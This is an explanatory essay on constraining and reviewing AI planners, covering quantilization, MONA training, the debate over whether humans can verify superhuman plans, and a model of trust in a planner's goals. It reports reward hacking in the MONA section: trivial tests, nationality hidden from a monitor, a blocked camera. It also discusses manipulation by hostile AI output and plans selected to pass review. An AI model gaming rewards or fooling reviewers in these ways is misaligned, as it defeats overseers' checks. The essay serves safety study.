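If nobody can write a complete goal, another option is to limit how hard the planner pursues an incomplete one. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method called *quantilization*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains how it works:

1. Start with a distribution of actions that you trust, such as the plans that human engineers might write, weighted by how likely they are to write them.
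2. Rank these actions by how well you expect them to achieve the goal.
3. Pick one at random from the top fraction q, using the same weights.

If q is 0.1, the system picks from the top 10%. If q is 1, it imitates the engineers. As q approaches zero, it becomes a planner that always takes the best-ranked action they might have chosen.

This puts a limit on hidden costs. Let γ(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) its hidden cost, which can't be negative. The quantilizer keeps a slice of the trusted distribution with a total probability of q. To make the probabilities in that slice add up to 1, it divides each of them by q. Actions outside the slice get zero. So for every action,

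Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up all the actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the expected cost of trusting the engineers. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore has an expected cost at most ten times that of trusting the engineers, and one with q = 0.01 at most a hundred times.

Suppose the engineers are equally likely to write any of 1,000 plans. One would contaminate the town's water at a cost of $10 million, and the others have no hidden cost. A randomly chosen plan has an expected hidden cost of $10,000. If the harmful plan ranks among the best 100, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses it one time in a hundred, for an expected cost of $100,000. If it ranks in the top ten and q = 0.01, the expected cost is $1 million. If it ranks first, a planner that always takes the top plan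 would choose it, at a cost of $10 million.

The board can use this method without knowing which plan is harmful. As *Explained simply quantilizers* summarizes Taylor's result, if all you know about the hidden harm is that the trusted distribution keeps it low on average, no method achieves more of the goal under the same worst-case limit. A common alternative is to penalize a system for choosing unusual actions. Ryan Carey's post *When to use quantilization* (2019) points out that such a system may still settle on a single action, which could be the one with all the hidden harm.

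Quantilization might also discourage a planner from seizing resources, because the engineers would rarely propose doing so. But this protection comes from the trusted distribution, and random selection alone may not provide it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* conjectures that if most goals favor one set of options over another, most quantilizers will too, provided the trusted distribution makes every option in the favored set at least as likely as any option in the other.

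#### What quantilization costs and assumes

A quantilizer rarely chooses the best plans, just as it rarely chooses the worst. If its trusted distribution were AlphaGo's model of human play, which gave move 37 a 1-in-10,000 chance, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would play that move at most 1% of the time.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that quantilizers are dangerous to the same extent that they are more powerful than the distribution they start from. The bell-curve example supports this, since both the score and the loss to things outside the goal fall by almost half. The best of 1,000 plans scores about 4.6 and takes 2.3 from those things, while a random plan from the top 100 scores about 2.5 and takes 1.2. Quantilization helps much more when the hidden harm is concentrated in a few rare plans, as in the contamination example, than when every good plan does a little.

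The limit also weakens when the system makes many decisions. If a harm requires two particular choices in a row, quantilizing each separately with q = 0.1 can make it a hundred times as likely. With three hundred instructions, the limit is meaningless. The board would have to quantilize whole plans, which requires a trusted distribution over them. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions by assuming that the harm from each decision is independent of the others. That assumption fails if the hospital loses pressure only when a combination of valves is closed.

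The limit also does not cover hidden benefits. If Greaves is right, an ordinary plan may lead to enormous unforeseen harms and enormous unforeseen benefits that balance in expectation. A quantilizer could multiply the harms by up to 1/q and lose the benefits. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that the quantilizer's guarantee requires an upper bound on how good the hidden effects can be. If the effects have neither an upper nor a lower bound, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

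Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple computer games, giving each system a flawed goal. In one, a simulated hopping robot was supposed to travel forward but was rewarded for leaning forward. Systems that fully optimized the flawed goals scored well on them but badly on the real ones, and the hopping robot fell over. The quantilizers did better than these systems in all three games. One quantilizer, with q = 0.01, also clearly beat plain imitation of human players in the hopping game. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, even in pinball, the only game in which the theory offered a guarantee. Carey's quantilizers were neural networks that only approximated the method, so these results don't contradict the mathematics, but they do show that a real system can fall short of it.

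LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes quantilization as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. For the water board, the main difficulty would be the trusted distribution. If the planner can choose only plans the town's engineers might have written, it will be safe in the ways their plans are safe, but the board wanted a planner better than the engineers.

### MONA

Another way to limit a planner is to change what it is rewarded for during training. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns to repeat those that lead to high rewards, including rewards that arrive many steps later. It can therefore discover a long strategy that no person would have thought of. It can also learn *reward hacking*, which means getting a high reward in a way its designers didn't want. If the hack takes several steps, each step may look harmless.

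Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a training method called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. An ordinary system learns to choose the action that maximizes

reward now + expected future rewards.

A system trained with MONA learns to maximize

reward now + the overseer's approval.

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can look as far ahead as they like but must not base the approval on what actually happens. The system can still learn to carry out long plans, as long as the overseer can see the point of each step. A step that would help only through a later trick the overseer hasn't thought of gets no extra approval.

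The researchers built three tests in which ordinary training leads to hacking.

| Test | What the system should do | The hack |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Write tests for a program, then write the program | Write tests that are correct but very easy to pass |
| Loans | Rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewritten version | Hide the nationality in the wording |
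| Camera | Push one block into a hole, at which point a camera ends the game | Block the camera and push in two blocks |

The first two tests used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. Ordinary training and MONA gave it the same rewards for each step and differed only in whether a reward at the end could also reinforce the earlier step.

In the programming test, the ordinary system earned higher rewards than the MONA system but wrote worse programs, which did badly on better tests that the system hadn't seen. Both systems tried the hack during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

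In the loan data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinary system learned to avoid the penalty and still scored higher than was possible without using nationality. When the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English" in one application, the system described the same finances in a more doubtful tone. The MONA system got close to the best score possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

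These tests also suggest that the monitor had little effect. The researchers once reversed its reward by accident, rewarding the system for mentioning nationality, and the results were much the same. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the original team's data for neural networks in the camera test. The ordinary system blocked the camera in 91.5% of games and did what the designers intended in 7.7%. The MONA system never blocked the camera and behaved as intended in 99.9% of games.

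#### What MONA costs and assumes

Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA will almost by definition earn less reward than ordinary training. With MONA, a move like AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn, because human experts couldn't see its point when AlphaGo played it. The loss is worth accepting only if the stated reward is unreliable, and in Go it is perfectly reliable because the rules define winning. Because of this loss, they advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025 and proposed it for future systems whose hacks people might be unable to detect.

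The method also depends on where the approval comes from. An overseer who waits to see whether a step worked before judging it will reward tricks that work. In a further loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made after reading each summary. The system soon learned to influence the copy by changing the summary's tone, and the loan decisions depended on nationality again.

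In the original camera test, approval was essentially perfect because it was calculated from a policy that already behaved as intended. Heath instead got approval from simple models that had learned to recognize good and bad behavior. The best resulting system never blocked the camera but behaved as intended in only 11.9% of games. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, so it may have avoided the hack only because it had learned to do very little.

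MONA can't prevent a hack that takes a single step, even with a good overseer. In the programming test, the system could still write a program that simply stored the expected answers. The steps have to be small enough for the overseer to evaluate, but a very capable system might do serious harm in one small step. The system also still has a reason to make each step look better to the overseer than it is.

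MONA helps with side effects mainly because it doesn't select plans for consequences the overseer failed to predict. Ordinary training could teach the water board's planner to deprive the hospital of water by closing a set of valves, if doing so freed up water or money that later helped reduce leakage. Training could reinforce this even if nobody noticed the connection. Under MONA, training has no tendency to favor a harm that emerges only from many separate steps, so such a harm is closer to the unforeseen effects of helping the old lady. But the overseer must still care about the hospital when judging each step. An overseer who approves whatever seems likely to reduce leakage gives the planner the same incomplete goal, and may approve three hundred reasonable instructions that together leave the hospital without enough water.

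## Whether reading a plan reveals what it will do

An amateur who couldn't have guessed Kasparov's next move may still understand it once Kasparov has played it. If Kasparov gives up his queen, his opponent has only one legal reply, and a knight then gives checkmate, the amateur can follow the moves in a few seconds and see that the sacrifice wins. But if Kasparov gives up a pawn to put his pieces on better squares, and the benefit comes twenty moves later, the amateur could study the move for hours without learning whether it was good.

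Vinge's principle applies to both moves only until Kasparov makes them, because it concerns choices the observer hasn't seen yet. It holds because anyone who could predict his moves could also play them. But people can judge a move they couldn't have found themselves, just as they can tell whether a key fits a lock without being able to cut one. The water board's members couldn't have written their planner's three hundred instructions, but they may still be able to work out what the instructions will do, depending on why the plan works.

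### The air conditioner

We need a further premise to conclude that a reviewer can't judge a smarter agent's plan. Arbital calls this premise *strong uncontainability*. An agent is strongly uncontainable if it knows facts we don't and can use them to devise strategies that we wouldn't recognize in advance as successful.

Arbital's example is somebody in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. If a visitor suggests running cold river water over the surfaces of the house, the owner may not have thought of it but will see at once why it should help. An air conditioner compresses a gas, which heats it, and lets the gas lose that heat outdoors. The gas then expands and becomes cold enough to chill the air indoors. The owner doesn't know how pressure affects temperature, or that electricity can drive a motor, and so could study every pipe in a drawing of the machine without finding a reason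 to expect cold air. An owner who happened to imagine the exact blueprint wouldn't expect it to work either.

This differs from the amateur's trouble with the pawn sacrifice. The amateur knows all the rules of chess and, with unlimited time, could work out whether the sacrifice wins. The owner of the house would have to discover some physics, which takes experiments as well as thought.

Strong uncontainability depends on the domain and on what the observer already knows. A few lessons about gases would let the owner understand the drawing. A more troubling possibility is that people could never understand some useful strategies, however well somebody explained them, just as a chimpanzee could never understand an air conditioner. Nobody knows whether such strategies exist.

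The definition concerns only whether we can see that a strategy will succeed. The medieval owner might notice that the machine is heavy enough to break the rafters without knowing why it cools the air. The opposite case is the bigger danger for the water board, whose members may see exactly why lower pressure reduces leakage but miss what it does to the hospital. Real air conditioners had a similar problem. From the 1930s manufacturers filled many cooling machines with chlorofluorocarbons. Engineers understood how the machines worked, but it was 1974 before the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases could destroy the ozone layer.

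Most of the best modern solutions to the tenth century's practical problems would probably use something that nobody at the time could have checked on paper, which gives some reason to expect strong uncontainability. The case against it is stronger in domains that we know well. Engineers have had good equations for water in pipes since the nineteenth century, so it would be astonishing if the board's planner relied on an unknown law of hydraulics. The apparent absence of other civilizations is also weak evidence against strong uncontainability. If faster-than-light travel to new places were possible, somebody would probably have reached us by now, so it's a little less likely that even a very smart agent will discover it.

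### Yudkowsky's case against inspection

Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that people couldn't make a superhuman AI safe by inspecting what it produces. The argument is part of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, will kill everyone. Four of the points bear on reading a plan:

- **Point 28.** An AI that is smarter than us in some domain searches options that we don't. We can't check all the possibilities it examines or see all the consequences of its outputs.
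- **Point 29.** An output has its real effects only after passing through the world, which we don't fully know. People therefore can't inspect the output and determine whether its consequences will be good.
- **Point 30.** If people couldn't have made a plan themselves, it relies on something they didn't know, at the least that this sequence of actions leads to the result they want. They then won't be competent to work out all its results.
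- **Point 36.** In a complicated domain that we understand poorly, such as the human mind, a superintelligence could defeat us by methods that we wouldn't understand even if we saw them. Yudkowsky compares this to showing someone in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner.

Point 30 is about plans for a "pivotal act", an action powerful enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky thinks somebody must use an AI to carry out such an act, and he argues that no AI output could do this safely if its safety depended on people checking it first. Even if he is right, people may be able to check many less ambitious plans.

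The first half of point 28 matters less than it may seem, because a reviewer only needs to know what a plan will do to judge whether it is acceptable. The reviewer would need to know about the alternatives only to judge whether the plan is the best one available. *On AGI Ruin*, a point-by-point reply by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, agrees with most of the list but draws a similar distinction. Mowshowitz imagines an AI vastly better at mathematics than Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, that occasionally cheats on a step of a proof. Tao might still be able to read its proofs and correctly identify the ones in which it cheated.

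Point 29 is true, but it applies to everyone's plans, so it doesn't show that a smarter planner's plans are harder to read than an ordinary person's. The town's own engineers also carry out their plans in a world they don't fully know, and Greaves's example of helping an old lady across the road shows how little anyone can foresee of the effects of even a simple act. A better reason to worry about the smarter planner is that it searches harder, and so is more likely to find plans that succeed at the expense of whatever its goal leaves out.

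The reasoning in point 30 has a gap, because a reviewer who couldn't have found a plan may still see what it will do once they learn that it works. Someone who doesn't know a safe's combination doesn't know which turns will open it, but once they learn the combination, they know everything they need to know about what those turns will do. An amateur who sees Kasparov's mating sacrifice is in the same position. The exception is a plan that works for a reason the reviewer doesn't know. Point 30 therefore depends on the air conditioner example from point 36, and is only as strong as the case for strong uncontainability in the domain concerned.

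Yudkowsky also defends point 30 by comparing the AI to a person. He says you couldn't guarantee that you understood every effect of a plan made by someone as smart as you who was trying to fool you. The argument is convincing, but it depends on the planner's wish to deceive and would hold even if the planner were no smarter than the reviewer.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepted much of the list but called the claim that people couldn't verify an AI's proposals "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He thought checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every area of research and development. He also doubted that AI systems would necessarily know many things that people don't. They might know roughly the same things slightly better, or understand less and think much faster. They might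 also build most of their scientific knowledge by explicit reasoning that human scientists would recognize. If so, an AI's plan would come with reasons that people could follow, and strong uncontainability would be less common than the air conditioner example suggests.

Mowshowitz is somewhere between the two. He expects that people couldn't check designs for nanotechnology, but he isn't convinced that every pivotal act is uncheckable. He adds that reading a hostile AI's output is risky because the AI can use it to manipulate the reader. Vinge's prisoner uses the same kind of access to escape, by giving helpful advice.

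### Is checking easier than producing?

When asked for examples, Christiano said it is easier to recognize a good computer science paper than to write one, and easier to confirm that general relativity explains what astronomers see than to come up with the theory. He also said it is much easier to tell that a computer chip is good than to build one.

Several of these examples involve more than reading. Christiano would judge a chip by running experiments on it. He would judge software by using it, asking its author for explanations, and having the author write tests. The water board can ask for explanations, but it has to vote before it sees how the plan turns out. A fairer comparison would be judging a chip from its design alone. Christiano thinks this is also easier than producing the design, but says he has less firsthand experience of it.

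The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks people have this impression because they mostly deal with problems whose solutions are easy to check. One of his counterexamples is that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop.

Christiano replied that a buyer doesn't need to judge every possible program. If you ask for a program that stops and can't tell whether the one you get will, you can send it back and ask for a simpler one. The water board could likewise reject any instruction it doesn't understand. This would protect the board from many mistakes, but the board would also give up whatever the planner could achieve only by methods that are hard to explain.

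Sending work back also helps only with problems the reviewer notices. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth considers things he has bought, such as a keyboard, a water bottle and a refrigerator. He claims that if he researched one of them thoroughly, he would usually find that it was worse than it should be in some way he hadn't noticed. Since buyers don't notice, manufacturers have little reason to fix such problems. He expects the same when people hand difficult work to AI systems, because they won't know what to pay attention to.

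One reader had the opposite experience, mostly discovering clever features when learning more about popular products. Wentworth says that his claim is testable but that testing it would take deep research into many different things. Both sides are relying on anecdotes for now.

Wentworth's refrigerator raises another difficulty, because he can't write down a test for whether a refrigerator is the best one for him by his own long-term values. If an AI gave him a proof that it was, he couldn't tell whether the proof made the right assumptions about those values. A reader objected that nobody has stated this problem precisely, so it isn't an example of a problem whose solution is hard to check. That seems right, but reviewers often face problems that haven't been stated precisely. Members of the water board might know exactly how low the pressure will fall in the hospital's top-floor bathrooms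 and still disagree about whether that is acceptable.

Wentworth and Christiano also disagreed about how much it matters that few striking examples of uncheckable flaws have been produced. Wentworth thinks this is weak evidence that such flaws are rare, because we would mostly fail to notice them even if they were common. Christiano suggests looking at cases where the truth eventually comes out. For example, someone who claims that a program has a security hole can prove it by breaking in, even if nobody can follow their reasoning. He also mentions a contest in which programmers hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code. In the entries he had looked at, laypeople could quickly recognize the trick once somebody pointed it out.

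A flaw may be hard to find but easy to confirm, so the board could hire a second expert, or use a second AI system, to look for flaws in the plan. The members would then only have to understand each complaint. This depends on the critic being good enough to find the flaws and willing to report them, so a report of no flaws is only weak evidence that the plan is sound.

Experiments in which language models check one another's answers give each side some support. Models can often judge answers, especially to easy problems. But models that are better at solving problems are generally also better at checking answers, and a weak model's mistakes are easier to catch than a strong model's. A reviewer much less capable than the planner is therefore likely to be worse at checking, and the planner's mistakes, though fewer, are likely to be harder to catch.

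Christiano is probably right about most fields in which people can test the finished product. But when people have to approve a plan in advance, Wentworth's argument holds if even one important property is hard to check. The board could understand 299 of the 300 instructions and still approve a plan whose remaining instruction cuts off the hospital.

### What a computer can check

Mathematical proofs are the best case for checking. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring countries differ, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found an error. If somebody writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can now rule out such mistakes by checking that each step follows from earlier ones.

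Suppose an AI system produces a new method for solving 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true" can all hold at once. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations of true and false, so trying them all becomes impractical as n grows. The system also supplies a proof in Lean that its method always gives the right answer and takes far less time than trying every combination.

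Nobody would have to trust the AI to accept this result, because a computer can check every step of the proof. The usual reasons for believing a planner, such as its skill and record, don't matter here. The proof would be equally good if the AI had found the steps by luck or had wanted to mislead everyone.

Somebody still has to check that the formal statement matches what people meant. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions describe a real computer. Suppose the definitions let a computer multiply numbers of any length in a single step. Such a machine could do an enormous amount of work in each multiplication and solve very hard problems quickly. Lean could accept a correct proof that a method is fast on this machine, even though the method would be far too slow to use on any real one. Reading the definitions is usually far less work than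 reading the proof, but it takes a person who knows what the theorem is supposed to mean.

Wentworth describes the same difficulty with ordinary software. If a contractor sends him code, he could in principle use formal tools to verify that it does what he wants, but he thinks that writing down exactly what he wants would take at least as much work as writing the code.

Reading a proof also doesn't reveal what will happen once people know the theorem. A fast enough method for 3-SAT could help people break many of the codes that protect private messages, but a proof that the method works wouldn't include this consequence.

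For the water board, a computer could check that no two instructions require the same valve to be open and shut at the same time. It could also simulate the network and confirm that the pressure at the hospital never falls below a set limit. This second check is valuable, but somebody has to think to include the hospital, and the town's pipe map has to be correct. If the map leaves out an old connection, the simulation may be wrong about the real network even if every calculation is right.

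### What a reviewer can learn to check

People can be taught to understand some plans that they can't read at first. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) with AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself without human supervision. They developed a method for extracting new chess concepts from the program and found positions that illustrated them. Four top grandmasters studied these positions and became better at solving them. The researchers conclude that AlphaZero may contain chess knowledge that humans don't yet have but can learn.

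This is encouraging evidence against the chimpanzee comparison, at least for chess. But it comes from only four people, all among the best players in the world, and an amateur might have learned nothing from the same positions. The study also doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people couldn't be taught. And solving more positions of a familiar type is easier than judging whatever AlphaZero might play next.

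Teaching works best if the student can test the lesson separately from the plan. A visitor could show the medieval owner that compressing air in a hand pump warms the pump, and that air cools when it expands. The owner could repeat both experiments, which would give him a reason to believe the air conditioner would work without relying on the visitor's honesty. If the only way to test the lesson were to build the whole machine, the owner would have to take the lesson on trust.

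The board's planner might explain that valve 14 stays shut to send water through a newer main and reduce the strain on an old one. A local engineer could close the valve for a night and measure the flow in both pipes. Checking three hundred instructions this way would take a long time, though the board could start with the ones hardest to undo.

However, an explanation of why a plan works may leave out its side effects. A planner that cares only about leakage has no particular reason to mention the hospital. The board would have to ask about the hospital and anything else it wanted to protect.

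### What only carrying out the plan can show

Chemists can know the exact structure of a new drug and have a good theory of why it should work, but they still need to test it on patients. The human body is too complicated for them to predict the effects from the structure. Drug trials start with small doses and few people to limit the harm if something goes wrong. The board could likewise lower the pressure in one district for a week before lowering it across the town.

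Trying a plan doesn't always show which parts of it work. Wentworth imagines a product that works only if all 100 people who build it do their jobs correctly. If the product fails, a person who built part of it would need an expensive investigation to find out whether that part was to blame. If the town's leakage fell by only a tenth, the board might likewise struggle to find out which of the three hundred instructions had failed.

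Research ideas also usually need to be tested. They are useful for measuring foresight because experts can judge an idea on paper before someone else carries it out.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, did this with 43 ideas for new ways of prompting language models. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the other 24. Expert reviewers had already scored all the written proposals. The team assigned the ideas at random to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each on the experiments and wrote short papers about the results. Then 58 reviewers, who didn't know which ideas came from the AI, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects.

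| Average score out of 10 | On paper | After the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, overall | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| AI ideas, overall | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Human ideas, effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| AI ideas, effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 |

The AI's ideas looked better on paper, but their scores fell much further than the human ideas' scores. The human ideas ended slightly ahead, though that final difference could easily be due to chance.

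The scores given to the written ideas also did little to predict which ones would turn out best. For overall quality, the correlation between the scores before and after the ideas were carried out was 0.16 for the human ideas and −0.09 for the AI ideas, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. With so few ideas, either figure could be off by 0.4 or more. Different people scored the ideas each time, so some of the mismatch reflects differences in taste.

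The reviewers' comments help explain the drop. When they read only the proposals, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and judged how interesting it would be if it did. After the experiments, they could see whether it had worked, and they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. Some flaws could have been found from the start. For example, a reader could have discovered with a search that one AI idea relied on a nonexistent collection of ethical dilemmas.

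These results can't show how well people would judge a smarter planner's plans, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not a better researcher than the people reviewing its ideas. They also cover only one narrow kind of research, and they measure whether a method was good, not whether it had harmful side effects. They do show that a plan can impress experts for reasons that have little to do with how it will turn out.

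#### How far experts agree

Readers of the same plan may not agree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. When the researchers chose between proposals on the same question, they agreed only 53% of the time, about as often as they would by chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Afterward, their agreement with researchers outside the pair was 49%, so discussion didn't help in general. It may have helped those who felt strongly confident, whose agreement with outsiders was 59% before discussion and 68% after.

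To build a test for AI models, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had rated one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of these choices. A stricter comparison gave 83%, but it covered only 50 of the pairs. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed with 60%. The other models' scores were within the margin of error of guessing.

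Nobody carried out the proposals, so the study measures agreement but not accuracy. Experts can agree and be wrong, but disagreement limits how accurate they can be on average. If two people disagree about 47% of the pairs, and each pair has a right answer, one of them is wrong about each of those pairs. Even if both are right about all the others, their average accuracy can't exceed 76.5%.

#### Experts against a trained forecaster

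In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave experts summaries of two competing methods from published papers and asked them to predict which had done better on a set of standard tests. Twenty-five experts, in groups of five, judged 45 pairs in areas they knew, spending an average of nine minutes on each pair.

| Forecaster | Correct out of 45 | Accuracy |
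|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| Trained AI system | 29 | 64.4% |

The experts' majority vote did no better than random guessing. The second row is biased in the experts' favor, because the researchers picked the best expert on each topic using their results on the same pairs. With only 45 pairs, chance could move any of these figures by about 15 percentage points.

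Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, only modestly more than the roughly 69% expected if five people tossed coins. But the experts shared one mistake, often favoring the more mathematically complex method when it was the worse one.

The AI system combined a program that searched earlier papers with a version of GPT-4.1 that the researchers had trained on the results of 6,000 earlier comparisons. It was right on 77% of the full set of 1,585 pairs, which the experts didn't judge. Without the training, GPT-4.1 did no better than guessing. The summaries and the earlier papers therefore contained useful clues about the results, though the experts mostly failed to use them. On 33 unpublished ideas the system was right 21 times, and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

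The test covers only which of two methods scored higher, and their scores are often close. Its results don't show whether engineers can predict what happens when they shut a valve, because engineers have equations for that and researchers have none for prompting methods. The experts also had short summaries and only a few minutes, while the board could spend weeks on its plan.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also found that training helps. Its small trained models matched or beat the leading general-purpose ones at predicting which idea would succeed, though only in language-processing research.

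A water board with records of enough past repair plans and their results might train its own forecaster. The forecaster might predict the fall in leakage better than anyone in town, but it would predict harm to the hospital only if somebody had recorded such harms. It also might not help the board understand the plan. Wen and colleagues describe their own system as a black box and can't rule out that it relies on misleading clues. A board that followed such a forecast would be relying on a second system because it couldn't assess the first system's plan.

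## How the planner's goals change the value of the same plan

Suppose two towns have identical pipes, and each receives a repair plan from a different AI system. By coincidence, the plans are identical, including the instruction to keep valve 14 shut through March. One system's goal is to reduce leakage without harming anyone in the town. A construction company set up the other system with the goal of bringing the company as much digging work as possible.

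The two plans would have the same effects on the pipes. But neither board can work out all of its plan's effects, and the first board has a better reason to expect the unknown ones to be good. The plan therefore has a higher expected value for the first board, even though the text is the same. A board that could work out every effect wouldn't need to know who wrote the plan, just as nobody needs to trust the author of a computer-checked proof.

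### The argument for trust

The reasoning behind the first board's confidence has five steps:

1. Reading the plan doesn't tell the reviewer about all of its important effects.
2. The reviewer has to forecast the remaining effects from something other than the text.
3. The best available evidence is what the planner was aiming at and how well it aims.
4. This forecast can decide whether the plan is worth approving.
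5. So the reviewer should approve the plan only if they are confident enough in the planner's goals.

Whether step 1 is true depends on the domain and the plan. It is false for a plan to repaint the board's offices and probably true for three hundred instructions about valves, though Yudkowsky asserts it in *AGI Ruin* for everything a superhuman AI produces.

Step 3 can be challenged because reviewers often have other evidence. Old records might show that repair plans usually run a fifth over budget, whoever writes them. A trial in one district would also help, but it wouldn't reveal a harm that appears only when the whole network changes.

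Step 4 fails if something limits the damage, so the argument applies to some plans much more than to others. If the hospital had its own tank and pumps, the board could accept more uncertainty about the valves and might reasonably approve a plan from a planner it distrusted.

### What an unexplained instruction is worth

Closing valve 14 makes the water cloudy in a few streets. Suppose the board counts this as a loss of 1 and can see no benefit. The instruction is then worth −1, judged by its text alone.

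A capable planner that shares the board's goals would have included the instruction only if some benefit outweighed the cloudy water. Suppose such instructions are worth +4 on average. If the planner's goals conflict with the board's, the hidden reason might be that an old main will burst and the town will have to buy a new one. Call that −8. A board that is 80% sure the planner shares its goals should value the instruction at

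0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 8 = +1.6.

At 50% confidence the value is −2, and the board breaks even at about 67%. By the same reasoning, a surprising move from a strong chess player is good news for anyone who wants that player to win.

Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, consider an adviser who is much more skilled than the recipient and may be either a friend or an enemy. They observe that such advice is probably either much better or much worse than it looks. A more skilled adviser increases this difference. If a better planner doubled both effects, the instruction would be worth +8 or −16. The board would still break even at 67%, but a mistake about the planner's goals would do twice as much harm.

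The value of instructions that the board understands doesn't depend on the planner in this way. Replacing a main that bursts every week will stop the bursts no matter who suggested it.

If the planner's goal merely leaves out something the board cares about, such as the hospital, the board should expect the plan to deliver the benefit but closely examine whatever competes with that benefit.

### How confident the board has to be

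A simple model can combine what the board learns from the text with what it believes about the planner. Suppose that approving the plan gains the town 1 if the planner shares the board's goals and loses 9 if it doesn't. Refusing gains and loses nothing. If p is the probability that the planner shares the board's goals, approving is worth

p − 9(1 − p),

which is positive only if p is above 90%.

Before reading the plan, the board thinks the planner is equally likely to share the board's goals or to have conflicting ones. The board's review passes 90% of plans from planners that share its goals. How much the board learns from a pass depends on how often the review rejects plans from planners with conflicting goals.

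| Bad plans caught | Confidence after a pass | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | Approve |
| 90% | 90% | Break even |
| 80% | 82% | Refuse |
| 10% | 50% | Refuse |

If there are 100 good plans and 100 bad ones, the review in the third row passes 90 good plans and 20 bad ones, so 90 of the 110 plans it passes, or about 82%, are good. In the last row, it passes 90 of each, so the members know no more about the planner than they did before opening the plan.

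The general rule is

odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of good plans ÷ pass rate of bad plans).

The ratio on the right measures how much the board learns from a plan passing review. It is 18 when the review catches 95% of bad plans, 4.5 when it catches 80%, and 1 when it catches 10%. The ratio was close to 1 for the experts who barely beat guessing when they compared research ideas.

To approve the plan, the board needs odds of more than 9 to 1 that it is good. Those odds can come from a good review, a well-founded belief about the planner, or some of each. A board that starts out 80% confident needs to catch only 60% of bad plans, while one that starts at 10% needs to catch about 99%. The board has to rely more on the planner's goals as the pass rates for good and bad plans get closer together.

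The 90% threshold depends on the stakes. If the board could stop the plan early and cut the possible loss from 9 to 4, the threshold would fall to 80%, and a review that catches 80% of bad plans would be good enough.

The model is too pessimistic because it treats every plan from a planner with conflicting goals as harmful. If only a third of such plans lost 9 and the rest gained 1, the threshold before any review would be 70%.

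Shared goals don't guarantee a good plan either. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026), teams of AI agents with planted impostors played chess. Two of the versions with an overseer produced 17 moves of the worst grade. In 16 of them, most of the honest agents had recommended the move before the overseer's report could affect them. So when a board finds a terrible instruction, the planner may have made a mistake without meaning any harm.

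### Plans chosen to pass review

The board might measure its catch rate by planting errors in old plans and counting how many the members find. This rate can be far higher than the share of errors they would catch in plans that somebody selected because they would pass.

Insurers face a similar problem, called *adverse selection*. *Signaling Games* (Sobel 2007) gives an example in which safer drivers buy cheap partial insurance and riskier drivers buy full cover. An insurer that priced full cover for the average driver would lose money, because the drivers who buy it are riskier than average.

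Suppose the board's review has a 90% chance of passing each good plan and a 5% chance of passing each bad one. Now suppose planners can predict the board's verdict, and they write several drafts and submit one that will pass, if they have one.

| Drafts written | Bad planners with a draft that passes | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 2 | 10% | 91% |
| 3 | 14% | 88% |
| 10 | 40% | 71% |
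| 45 | 90% | 53% |

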